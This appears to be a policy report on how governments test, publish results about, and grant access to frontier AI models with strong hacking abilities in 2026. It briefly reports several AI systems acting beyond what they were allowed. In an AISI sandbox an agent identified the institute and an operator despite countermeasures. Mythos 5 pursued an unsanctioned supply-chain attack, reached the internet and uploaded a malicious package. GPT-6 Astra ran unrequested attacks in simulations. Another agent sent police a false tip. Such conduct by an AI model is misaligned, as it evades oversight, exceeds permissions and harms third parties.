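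China might lengthen the lead by restricting its own models. Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026) reports that on 16 October China's commerce ministry published a draft that would restrict or ban exports of 40 technologies. The draft would ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets, and it could limit overseas use of models judged to be "world-leading". It was still a proposal in mid-November.

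Chinese developers had begun to change their releases anyway. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot AI reduced the hacking abilities of their latest models, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship so that users couldn't download the full version. If other developers do the same, the best open-weight models may improve more slowly at hacking. But anyone who has already downloaded Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 can keep using it.

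In the United States, no further order like the one of 12 June appears to have become public by early December 2026. Ding and Anderson reported in mid-November that Mythos Preview was still available only to selected organisations, while ordinary subscribers can use a newer public model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page. Two bills in Congress would give the government clearer powers. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the homeland security secretary order a slowdown or shutdown of a model that could cause catastrophic harm, and the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary restrict a powerful model that posed an imminent, catastrophic risk. Either would bring access decisions closer to the statutory process that Anthropic asked for, though officials would still have to decide what evidence was enough to act on.

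US cyber agencies expected the new abilities to be widely used, including by cybercriminals and American adversaries, according to The Paypers' account of their joint statement on 2 December. The account mentions no new limits on who may use the models.

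## Decisions about what to publish

CAISI's tests helped end the restrictions on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026, but neither set of results appears to be public. Officials who receive a test result must decide whether to share it with the developer, other parts of government, allied governments or the public. These audiences need different details. A developer needs the exact requests that got past its safeguards so it can block them, while a hospital needs to know what kind of network the model can now break into.

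### Who receives the results

The table draws on AISI's blog, NIST's description of the American centre, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* and Executive Order 14409.

| Audience | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | AISI works with Anthropic and OpenAI on model security under voluntary arrangements | CAISI (now CAISSI) gives feedback under voluntary agreements; the NSA shares assessments "as appropriate" |
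| Other parts of government | AISI belongs to a ministry and works with the National Cyber Security Centre | CAISSI coordinates with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence bodies |
| Allied governments | Research findings, under agreements with countries such as the United States and Australia | Research findings, under a 2024 agreement with Britain; arrangements for classified NSA results are not publicly known |
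| Public | Selected scores and methods | Mainly assessments of Chinese open-weight models; no known NSA results |

AISI depends on developers' goodwill, so it has a reason to let them comment on a result before publication. This would do the public little harm if developers could only correct errors or remove trade secrets. If they could also block embarrassing scores, the published results would be little better than advertising, so readers need to know which rights a developer had.

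### AISI's choice of results

In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart published joint pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. AISI then mainly published results for groups of models, as in its December 2025 trends report. It returned to single-model reports when Claude Mythos Preview and then GPT-5.5 completed one of its cyber ranges. The Mythos Preview report, published in April 2026, was the first cyber evaluation of a single model on AISI's blog since the joint evaluations.

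AISI can publish quickly. It published its results for Mythos Preview within ten days of Anthropic's announcement, and its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with CAISI a week after that model's release. It took longer with GPT-6 Astra. Its findings on unrequested attacks appeared on 28 September, nearly four weeks after OpenAI designated the model Critical. Speed matters more for a model that anyone can download than for one like Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use.

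The institute tests far more than it reports on individually. For example, it helped test Fable 5's safeguards, but as of late October 2026 its blog had no post devoted to the results.

This selectivity can mislead readers. If AISI mainly reports record-breaking results, progress will look like a series of sudden jumps. If it holds back the most alarming results, the public will underestimate what models can do. A list of every model tested, with a note where AISI is withholding results, would let readers tell an unpublished test from no test. AISI would have to delay some entries, because a developer may not want competitors to know that an unreleased model exists.

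AISI publishes some findings that embarrass it. In April 2026 it reported that an AI agent inside one of its sandboxes (sealed test environments) had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of the human operators was, despite the staff's initial countermeasures.

### The restriction on CAISI's reports

CAISI had published only a small part of its work even before June 2026. In September 2025 it released an evaluation that found several DeepSeek models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. It then published evaluations of Kimi K2 Thinking, which it tested that November, and, in May 2026, of DeepSeek V4 Pro. These and the two joint evaluations from 2024 make five, but the centre had completed more than 40. It may have published others, and it may count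 several tests of one model separately. But most of its results seem to have reached only developers and officials, and its later public evaluations were mainly of Chinese models.

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the new executive order. The article, which the Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said that CAISI was still testing models internally and working with other agencies. They also said that in May White House officials had made CAISI remove an announcement about working with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company.

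In her quoted reply, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, but said the entire administration was working closely together and praised Cairncross. Some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more say over testing, so protecting secrets may not have been the only motive. The halt was easy to impose because CAISI's responsibilities aren't written into law.

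The halt on all assessments lasted less than six weeks after the report. On 17 July, CAISI (2026) released its findings on GLM-5.2, which it had completed nine days earlier. The full version, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), is 21 pages long, including appendices on methods. The Kimi K3 assessment followed on 23 July. Both came out before the White House finished its testing framework on 3 August, so officials may have relaxed the halt early or exempted Chinese models from it.

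An exemption would fit the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, which directed CAISI to publish, "as appropriate", evaluations of Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. In a letter of 13 August, Representative Ro Khanna (2026) reminded the commerce secretary of this directive, complained that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing on the subject, and asked why officials had blocked its reports. The GLM-5.2 summary is consistent with his complaint, since its key findings cover capabilities and safeguards but not censorship.

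*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, November 2026) reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That seems too broad, because a later NIST news list includes an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released on 14 August, and incident-handling practices published in October under the centre's new name. The AP may have meant safety reports on American models, or a halt that began later in the autumn. No new capability assessment devoted to an American model appears to have come out since June.

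Members of both parties have objected. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 26 June, asking them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He supported the NSA's part in testing but argued that open findings help other researchers. He also praised CAISI for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones. That comparison serves the government's interest in promoting American products. But if the centre publishes nothing else, defenders get an incomplete picture, because criminals can misuse American models too.

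### What publication can achieve

Publication can warn defenders before attackers have a model. The Kimi K3 assessment came out four days before Moonshot AI's planned deadline for making the weights public. A company with a small, poorly monitored network could learn from it that the model was able to compromise networks like its own. Four days is too short for most repairs, and a score doesn't tell the company which of its systems to fix. But the score can help security staff argue for money and attention.

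Published results also let outsiders compare one test with another. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. AISI separately estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched closed models from four to seven months earlier. The two estimates broadly agree, which makes both more credible. Nobody outside government could have noticed this agreement if either body had kept its result secret.

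Outsiders need more than the score to check a result properly. Sayash Kapoor, who studies evaluations of AI agents, told the AP that testers who look only at the final outcome can miss a serious mistake along the way. In a hacking test, the transcript might show that the model cheated. But the evidence most useful to critics is often the most dangerous to release, because a transcript of a successful attack can also serve as instructions for repeating it.

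Publication can also hold developers and officials to account. Anthropic's claim that CAISI thought highly of Fable 5's safeguards would be more credible if CAISI had published its own assessment. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice argued in the AP's report that officials should explain such decisions in public because they have "immense public consequence". The AP compared AI testing with car safety testing, in which the federal government crashes cars into walls and shares the data. The comparison supports publishing scores, but some details of a hacking test could help an attacker, a risk that crash data don't carry.

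### The risks of publication

Attackers can use published scores to choose a model. In its reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, CAISI disclosed that the safeguards on both models do not stop users from developing attacks. These disclosures probably gave criminals little help, since they could have tried the models themselves. Publishing is riskier when the model is unreleased and foreign spies might steal it.

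Publishing methods is riskier than publishing scores. In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal bypasses against the best-defended AI systems. In software security, researchers usually tell the owner about a flaw privately and allow time for a fix before publishing. In 2025, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre examined how far such practices could work for AI safeguards. Private disclosure suits models on the developer's own servers, where the developer can add a filter for every user at once, but it does little for open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

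Published test items can also end up in training data. Suppose that a suite has 70 tasks, that a model would normally solve half of them, and that it has learned the answers to ten. Its expected score is then

(60 × 0.5 + 10) / 70 ≈ 57%

If the government restricts models that score 55% or higher, ten leaked tasks are enough to get a model restricted that should have scored lower. Tasks can leak even if they aren't published. When a model runs on its developer's servers, the text of every task passes through them, so testers also need an agreement on what the developer may keep.

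Developers may stop cooperating if they expect a public result to cost them sales. In the Journal's report, AI analysts said the executive order could already affect release plans if companies feared that security officials would judge a model risky. The evidence so far suggests the risk of losing developers' cooperation is modest. AISI published results in April, and its May results covered a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview that Anthropic had supplied. Microsoft also agreed in May to work with the institute on testing high-risk capabilities. OpenAI lobbied to preserve CAISI's powers and wanted it to have more resources.

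Those companies had little reason to object, though. A high hacking score also helps a developer show that its model is powerful, and most of CAISI's published comparisons make American developers look good. AISI's September finding that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models is less flattering. If developers keep providing models after several results like that, that will be much stronger evidence that publication doesn't deter them.

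### Publishing scores but not tasks

Publishing scores while withholding tasks deals with most of the risk from attackers and much of the contamination problem. The Kimi K3 assessment, for example, describes the size of the range, The Last Ones, along with the number of steps, the token limit and the lack of defenders. It leaves out the flaws along the attack path, so readers can interpret the score without being able to rebuild the range.

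Keeping tasks private does less for trust and cooperation. Outsiders can't check whether a hidden task is faulty or measures what the tester claims, and a developer may fear a bad score however well the tester guards the questions. Testers could partly solve the problem of outside checking by publishing tasks once the strongest models solve them every time, since those tasks no longer distinguish between such models. They could also keep public and private sets of tasks of similar difficulty and compare scores. A model that scores 80% on the public set and 55% on the private one has probably seen some of the public tasks before.

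AISI has already made its testing software, Inspect, freely available, along with dozens of evaluations, and in March 2026 it introduced a benchmark that tests whether agents can break out of their sandboxes. A government that publishes its methods and some retired tasks, and lets a few vetted outsiders inspect the rest, would get most of the benefits of openness. It should publish scores by default, but delay them when a developer needs time to repair a bypass. Officials would then have to justify keeping a score secret, which they have rarely had to do in the United States.

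### Incident reports

On 9 October 2026 President Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). This Reuters report does not define an incident or mention a deadline or penalty. The incident practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published the same month were voluntary, so the task force may have meant "must" as a firm expectation rather than a legal duty.

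An incident report is a different kind of evidence from a test result. Testers choose the task, control the conditions and know how many attempts a model made, so they can calculate a success rate. An incident involves real systems and often behaviour that nobody requested, which makes it strong evidence that something can happen outside a test. It is poor evidence of how often, because the number of reports depends on three things:

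expected reports = N × q × d

The expected number of incident reports is Nqd, where N is the number of tasks that agents carry out, q is the chance that a task causes an incident, and d is the chance that someone notices and reports it. If a company's agents carry out a million tasks a month, with one incident per 100,000 tasks and half of the incidents reported, officials would expect five reports a month. They would expect ten if the company doubled its use of the model or if its staff noticed and reported every incident, although the model would be no more dangerous. Companies that monitor their models well could therefore look worse than those that don't. Officials should ask for the amount of use and the monitoring methods along with each report.

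Incidents can also reveal problems that tests of hacking skill don't detect. The AP describes an AI agent that sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, something that takes almost no hacking skill. The October demand might not cover such a case, depending on what the task force means by a security incident.

AISI has used evidence from both a real incident and simulations. After its own incident during cyber testing, it published a report and then, on 23 October, an investigation into why Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack. Such an attack reaches its targets through software they rely on. AISI's simulations with Astra measured how often another model did something similar. A real case can show testers which behaviour to look for, and they can then run repeated trials to estimate how often it occurs and whether a fix has reduced it.

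Incident reports need their own rules. They may identify victims or describe unrepaired flaws, so the government has good reason to receive the details privately at first. Other developers need a warning quickly if their models could cause a similar incident. The public can wait longer for the technical details, but a summary of what happened and whom it harmed could usually come out as soon as the affected organisations are safe.

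## Decisions about strengthening defences

A government that can't or won't restrict a model can still protect the systems the model might attack. It can warn their owners, set deadlines for repairs or help defenders get better tools. These measures also work against open-weight models, and against foreign models that the government has never tested. But they are slow, because thousands of organisations have to do the work, and the agency that ran the test has no authority over most of them.

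### From AISI's result to official advice

At the end of its April report on Claude Mythos Preview, AISI urged organisations to install security updates regularly, control access, configure systems securely and keep comprehensive logs, because the model could exploit weakly protected systems. AISI referred them to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that advises British organisations on cyber defence. The NCSC runs Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme for basic protections.

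On 15 April, eight days after Anthropic announced the model, the science secretary and the security minister wrote to business leaders. In *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), they cited AISI's test and asked boards to discuss cyber risk regularly, obtain Cyber Essentials certification and join the NCSC's free service that warns organisations of potential attacks. They also wrote that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months. AISI's February estimate was 4.7 months and applied only to cyber tasks.

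Six days later Ofcom, the communications regulator, wrote to operators of essential services, who already have legal security duties. In the letter, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*, Black (2026) told them to assess the risks from frontier models and follow the NCSC's framework for such operators, and promised to check on their progress. Black described Mythos Preview as "incrementally more capable" of exploiting flaws than earlier models, while the ministers had called it "substantially more capable" at cyber offence. Both letters relied on existing NCSC guidance, so the size of the improvement seems to have had little effect on what they asked for.

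On 1 May, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, warned organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of urgent updates as AI uncovers hidden flaws, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. Computer Weekly quoted him as expecting a "forced correction" of technical debt, the weaknesses that build up when developers put off repairs. SQ Magazine reported that the NCSC recommended automatic updates wherever possible, including on embedded devices. Defenders also add to this wave, because every flaw that a Project Glasswing member finds needs a repair that somebody must install.

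On 22 June the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning. The NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) gives the timeline as "not years, it is months". The agencies urged leaders to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, speed up patching, deal with unsupported systems, tighten access and rehearse their response to a breach. Futurescot reports that the NCSC and AISI's parent department have also developed a plan to use frontier AI nationally to find and respond to cyber risks.

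### Financial regulators

British banks already have to meet rules on operational resilience, so their regulators could respond without writing new rules. By 11 May the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) were assessing the risks and planning to brief leading banks, insurers and exchanges, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reported that the two regulators published a joint statement with the Treasury on 15 May.

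In the statement, published by the FCA, the authorities told firms to prepare to fix more flaws, more often and faster, with automation where appropriate. They said firms should also manage flaws in suppliers' products and open-source software, and take account of systems that vendors no longer support when making investment decisions. The authorities added in a footnote that they did not intend to introduce new expectations. Still, a bank that had ignored the statement would struggle to argue after a breach that it hadn't known about the risk.

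The authorities wrote that current models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could achieve, at higher speed and lower cost. Mythos Preview's results on expert-level practice tasks give this claim some support. But AISI's cyber ranges had no defenders, which the authorities didn't mention, and banks are among the better-defended targets.

### What section 2 of the order delivered

Section 2 of Executive Order 14409 deals with the systems that AI models might attack, and section 3 with testing the models. The deadlines in the table follow from the order's text in the Federal Register.

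| Task in section 2 | Due in 2026 | What can be established |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritise the defence of national security and military systems | 2 July | The order names no specific product by which to judge delivery |
| Issue directives for civilian federal systems | 2 July | CISA issued one on 10 June, 22 days early |
| Expand AI-enabled defensive services and ease access to tools for hospitals, banks and utilities | 2 July | The order sets no number of organisations to reach |
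| Form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | 2 July | The White House announced it on 14 July |
| Check whether grant programmes can fund AI tools that detect flaws | 2 July | The order doesn't require publication |
| Expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists | 1 August | The order doesn't require publication |

CISA's directive *BOD 26-04* (2026) sets the order in which civilian agencies repair flaws. The deadline for each flaw depends on whether people can reach the affected system from the public internet, whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of those that attackers have already used, whether an attacker can automate every step needed to exploit it, and whether the attacker would gain total or only partial control.

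If a flaw meets all four criteria, agencies have three days to fix it and must check whether someone has already broken in, CyberScoop reported. They can defer repairs for lower-risk flaws. CISA publishes its assessment of the last three criteria for every catalogued flaw. If better models let attackers automate more of their work, CISA could therefore change those assessments and shorten deadlines without a new directive.

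Agencies had 60 days to update their processes and 180 days, until 7 December, to meet the repair deadlines. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, made its matching rules mandatory from the same date. The directive doesn't bind hospitals, banks or utilities, though CISA encourages others to adopt similar practices.

The clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, coordinates searches for flaws so that organisations don't duplicate work, and helps decide which repairs come first. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) gives its launch date as 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. But the White House (2026) announced that Gold Eagle had "already begun" to receive and rank vulnerabilities, so the government may have formed it on time and publicised it late. The announcement gives no starting date or number of flaws Gold Eagle had handled.

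Participation is voluntary, and FedScoop reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended that choice the day after Trump signed the order. Gold Eagle could save defenders a lot of duplicated effort, but a small utility would still need someone to install the updates. A central store of unrepaired flaws would also be an attractive target for spies, so it would need to be well protected.

CISA is supposed to make certain tools easier to get, including covered frontier models. American Banker pointed out in July that the government had not named those models, so a community bank couldn't tell which ones this part of the order covered. A model that lists flaws would also do little for a hospital without staff to fix them. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), recommends that Congress fund help for small businesses,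 open-source developers and critical infrastructure operators.

### From a measured lag to a deadline

Defenders need to know roughly when anyone will be able to download a model like Mythos Preview so that they can prepare. AISI estimates how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding earlier closed models that perform about as well as a new open-weight model and counting the months between their releases. In July 2026 it put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

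| Open-weight model and test | Comparable closed model | Lag | Open-weight cost | Closed-model cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, 70 capture-the-flag tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | $6.12 per task | $15.17 per task (Opus 4.6) |
| GLM-5.2, The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months | About $46 per run | About $85 per run |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 70 capture-the-flag tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | $0.28 per task | $12.50 per task |
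| DeepSeek V4 Pro, The Last Ones | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | At least 7 months | $1.19 per run | About $85 per run (Opus 4.5) |

*Task costs cover only tasks that both models solved every time. Run costs are for 100 million tokens. All costs use developers' advertised prices.*

The headline estimate of the lag fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was further behind on the cyber range. AISI treats cyber-range results as weaker evidence because it has so few ranges. It also did little to draw out the open-weight models' full ability, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. An attacker could pay for about 71 range runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5, though the extra runs would help the attacker only if some succeeded.

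The lag can be turned into a date with simple arithmetic. If a closed model shows an ability on date c and the lag is g, defenders should expect an open-weight model with that ability around

D = c + g

A warning on date w leaves defenders D − w to prepare. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so a lag of 4 to 7 months puts D between 7 August and 7 November 2026. The ministers' letter came only eight days after the announcement. The Five Eyes statement came later and left between 46 and 138 days to prepare. Federal agencies did not have to meet CISA's repair deadlines until 7 December, a month after the latest estimate of D. With the 2025 lag of 6 to 10 months, D would have fallen between 7 October 2026 and 7 February 2027, and the agencies might have finished in time.

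AISI warned that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the sudden jump that Mythos Preview made. The results for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 are mixed. It was released on 16 July, and Moonshot has since published its weights, as TechInformed reported. It completed The Last Ones once, little more than three months after Anthropic announced the first model to do so. But on average it got only about as far as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released five months before Kimi K3. CAISI also reported that Kimi K3, unlike the strongest models, never gained full control of the target in ExploitBench's Chrome tasks.

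The testing company Irregular found a similar pattern on its own benchmark of long attacks. According to its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025, closed models began to succeed in early 2026, and Kimi K3 has now succeeded too, though less reliably than the strongest closed models.

The lag therefore depends on whether officials wait for a first success or for consistent ones. A first success is the safer basis for a deadline, because attackers can try many targets. If a model had a 10% chance of breaking into each of 20 similar networks, and the attempts were independent, it would have an 88% chance of breaking into at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰). Nobody knows whether Kimi K3's success rate would carry over to real networks.

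Even a well-measured lag doesn't apply to attackers who don't need to download a model. CSIS reports that, by most assessments, China either already has capabilities like those of Mythos or will develop them in slightly less than a year. iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'* reports that the Australian Signals Directorate, a cyber intelligence agency, warned that it was "no longer safe" to assume attackers would lag by many months. The agency also noted that researchers had reproduced many of Mythos Preview's discoveries with cheap open-weight models. Defenders should treat D as the latest sensible date to be ready, even though some criminals will take longer to learn to use a new model.

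### How long repairs take

In theory, four months is plenty of time to install updates. Before the 2026 results, the NCSC already advised organisations to update internet-facing systems within five days and to update operating systems and applications within a week, The Stack reported. An organisation that followed this advice would complete about 17 weekly rounds of updates in four months.

Many organisations are much slower. In 2024, organisations fully fixed 38% of the vulnerabilities that attackers were known to be exploiting, and in 2025 they fixed a smaller share. These figures come from a Verizon report on data breaches, cited by Tenable, a company that sells tools for managing vulnerabilities. Industrial operators that update quarterly might complete only one round of updates in four months.

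Updating everything by D would not end the problem, because organisations will have to install each new update before attackers exploit the flaw it repairs. Attackers can study the update to find that flaw, and CISA (2026) warned that AI may shorten the time before they exploit it. If updates appear at random times and an organisation installs them every k days, each one waits k/2 days on average. That is 3.5 days with weekly installation and about 45 days with quarterly installation. Organisations would do better to spend the preparation time on lasting improvements, such as automating updates, listing all their equipment and isolating machines they can't update quickly.

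Patching faster also carries risks, since a faulty update can stop a payment system or a hospital device. The FCA and its partners asked firms to manage those risks while patching faster. The NCSC's earlier guidance recommended testing updates and considering phased rollouts. An operator that can't safely patch a machine within days may have to disconnect it from the internet instead.

### Would governments have acted without the score?

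Most of these measures made sense before anyone tested Mythos Preview. Kendall and Jarvis wrote that the steps against AI-driven attacks were the same as those against traditional ones, and the Five Eyes agencies wrote that their recommended actions are "not new, but are now urgent". AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* notes that AISI and the NCSC had also published joint advice on using AI for defence before the Mythos result.

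CISA's directive revised rules from 2019 and 2021. HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive* lists AI-assisted attackers, the executive order and feedback from agencies among the reasons for it, but no test score. On 4 June, two days after Trump signed the order, CISA's acting director said the directive would come out that week, according to Daily Security Review's *CISA to Issue Binding AI Security Directive This Week* (2026). CISA therefore probably started drafting it before the order.

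The score had a clearer effect on timing in Britain. Ministers wrote to businesses within days and cited AISI's result, and Ofcom cited it the following week. Anthropic's announcement might have prompted similar letters. But a developer has a commercial interest in making its model sound powerful, and AISI's test meant ministers didn't have to rely on Anthropic's word.

There is less evidence that the result changed the scale of the response. Basic precautions are worth their cost even when the risk from AI is small, so a test result matters more for expensive measures, such as replacing a hospital's unsupported equipment years early. The British letters and the financial authorities' statement announced no funding for such measures, and section 2 of the American order only directed officials to look for funds in existing grant programmes.

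Governments could make better use of the tests by deciding in advance which results will lead to stronger measures. In April, British ministers could have announced that once an open-weight model completed The Last Ones, regulators would require essential services to isolate any system they update only quarterly. Kimi K3 would have triggered that rule in July.

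## Which governments get which models, and when

Kimi K3 could have triggered such a rule because any government can download it and run the test. To test a closed model, a government needs the developer's consent or a legal power, and the terms of access limit what it can learn from the test. The most important terms are the legal basis, the date access starts, the version of the model, the state of its safeguards, and any limits on using the model or publishing results.

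### CAISI's agreements with five developers

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. It has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. In May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

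NIST reports that the agreements cover tests before and after release, often of versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Testers from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow for work in classified settings. Classified work is especially useful for cyber tests because an intelligence agency may want to try a model on vulnerabilities or attack methods that it wouldn't show to a company's staff. CAISI also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists from across government who give feedback on the tests.

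NIST's announcement doesn't commit developers to submitting every model, and it gives no minimum time for testing. The 30-day access period under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary. The administration has also strongly influenced what CAISI publishes. In June, it reportedly halted the centre's assessments.

### AISI's voluntary access

Developers have often given AISI their models early. When Anthropic was giving Claude Mythos Preview mainly to American partners, it also let AISI test the model, as heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* notes. Anthropic later gave AISI a newer checkpoint.

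Like CAISI, AISI can get model versions with the safeguards off, and the gap between these and the public product may be growing. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the company trained Astra so that it can refuse more requests from users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk. A government that tested the public product through an ordinary account might be flagged for asking for help with hacking, and would then be testing a more cautious model than most customers use.

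The detailed terms of AISI's testing arrangements, including any right developers have to comment before publication, do not appear to be public.

### The European Union's two routes

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission and its AI Office demand access to models to evaluate them. It gives no such right to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which has obtained models through negotiation. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* treats ENISA's access as one of the first examples of the AI Act at work and cites Article 55 as the source of the power, but that article lists the duties of developers whose models pose systemic risk.

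Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office can request access to a model through an API (a connection that lets outside software send requests to the model) or by other technical means, including source code. It can also appoint independent experts to evaluate the model. The Act protects trade secrets that officials learn. It doesn't specifically mention access to versions with the safeguards removed.

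The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. The AI Office therefore can't count on Article 92 to get a model weeks before launch, though AISI sometimes gets one that early with the developer's consent.

ENISA waited five months for a Mythos model. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups called for the agency to get access, and a parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a hearing. The company declined, citing short notice. While Anthropic was under this pressure, George Osborne, the former British chancellor who led OpenAI's talks, wrote to the Commission offering access to a new OpenAI model, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

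After a meeting in San Francisco on 29 May, Anthropic invited the Commission to arrange access for ENISA, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that the agency would join Project Glasswing. A source told Agence Europe for *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* that the two sides still had to agree on how to keep the model secure on European systems. heise online, citing the Financial Times, reported that they also had to settle how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used Mythos.

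Both were reasonable to negotiate. Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 had reached the open internet during a misconfigured evaluation and uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. An agency that lets such a model examine its networks also needs to know what the supplier can see.

In June, US export controls barred foreign nationals from accessing Mythos 5. The controls lasted 18 days, but afterwards the model remained available only to approved American organisations, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, three months after selected partners had received it, as reported in Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). American restrictions may therefore explain more than 18 days of that delay.

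Those three months used up much of the head start that early access is supposed to give defenders. Selected partners got Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. If open-weight models catch up after four to seven months, the lag AISI measured in July, attackers could download an equivalent between 9 October 2026 and 9 January 2027. ENISA would have had one to four months to use the model before then.

Techzine reports that ENISA is allowed to use Mythos 5 only for defence and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. The Next Web pointed out that neither Anthropic nor the Commission had disclosed which configuration the agency was testing. If the purpose is defensive, ENISA may be searching European systems for flaws. Those searches would show what to repair, but would not measure how often the model succeeds at a standard set of attacks. The Commission was also planning a secure testing platform with its Joint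 Research Centre, due by the end of 2026. The platform could make systematic measurement easier.

OpenAI had already given ENISA GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Newman (2026), in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*. The agency then got GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. It waited much longer for Mythos 5, but the cases differ because OpenAI was releasing Astra widely, while Anthropic has never put Mythos 5 on general sale. ENISA did not get either model before the first outside users did.

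### Other governments

Access elsewhere is harder to trace. Techzine lists NATO among the roughly 200 members of Project Glasswing, and OpenAI began contacting EU member states about its model in the spring. Osborne said the aim was to help them defend their institutions, utilities and important infrastructure, so the contacts were about using the model, not necessarily evaluating it.

Japan has had an AI Safety Institute since 2024, but its government's access to Mythos-class models is less clear. Glasswing's June expansion reached more than 15 countries, but that doesn't mean all their governments can use the model, since a country's only member can be a bank or software company.

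| Arrangement | Legal basis | Timing | Model version | Safeguards | Limits on use or publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI and five US developers | Voluntary agreements | Before and after release | Includes unreleased models | Often reduced or removed | Some classified testing; administration influences publication |
| AISI and developers | Voluntary arrangements | Often before release | Pre-release versions and later checkpoints | Off in its latest range tests | Selected results published; full terms not public |
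| EU AI Office | AI Act, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Mainly once a model is on the EU market | Model under investigation | Act doesn't specify | For checking compliance or investigating systemic risk; trade secrets protected |
| ENISA and Mythos 5 | Negotiated with Anthropic | September 2026, three months after selected partners | Mythos 5, not 5.1 | Not disclosed | Defensive use only |
| ENISA and GPT-6 Astra | No use of legal powers reported | About a week after release | GPT-6 Astra | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

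### The request to withhold models from Britain

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it, but did not receive Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic's announcement described as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". By 10 September an insider had confirmed to reporters that AISI had been left out. AISI had been among the first bodies outside the United States to test the original Mythos.

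A likely explanation emerged two weeks later, on 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them (recounted in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Anthropic appeared to have complied, and wrote that it was working with the US government to expand access to partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible. As with the GPT-5.6 request in June, officials do not seem to have relied on any legal power.

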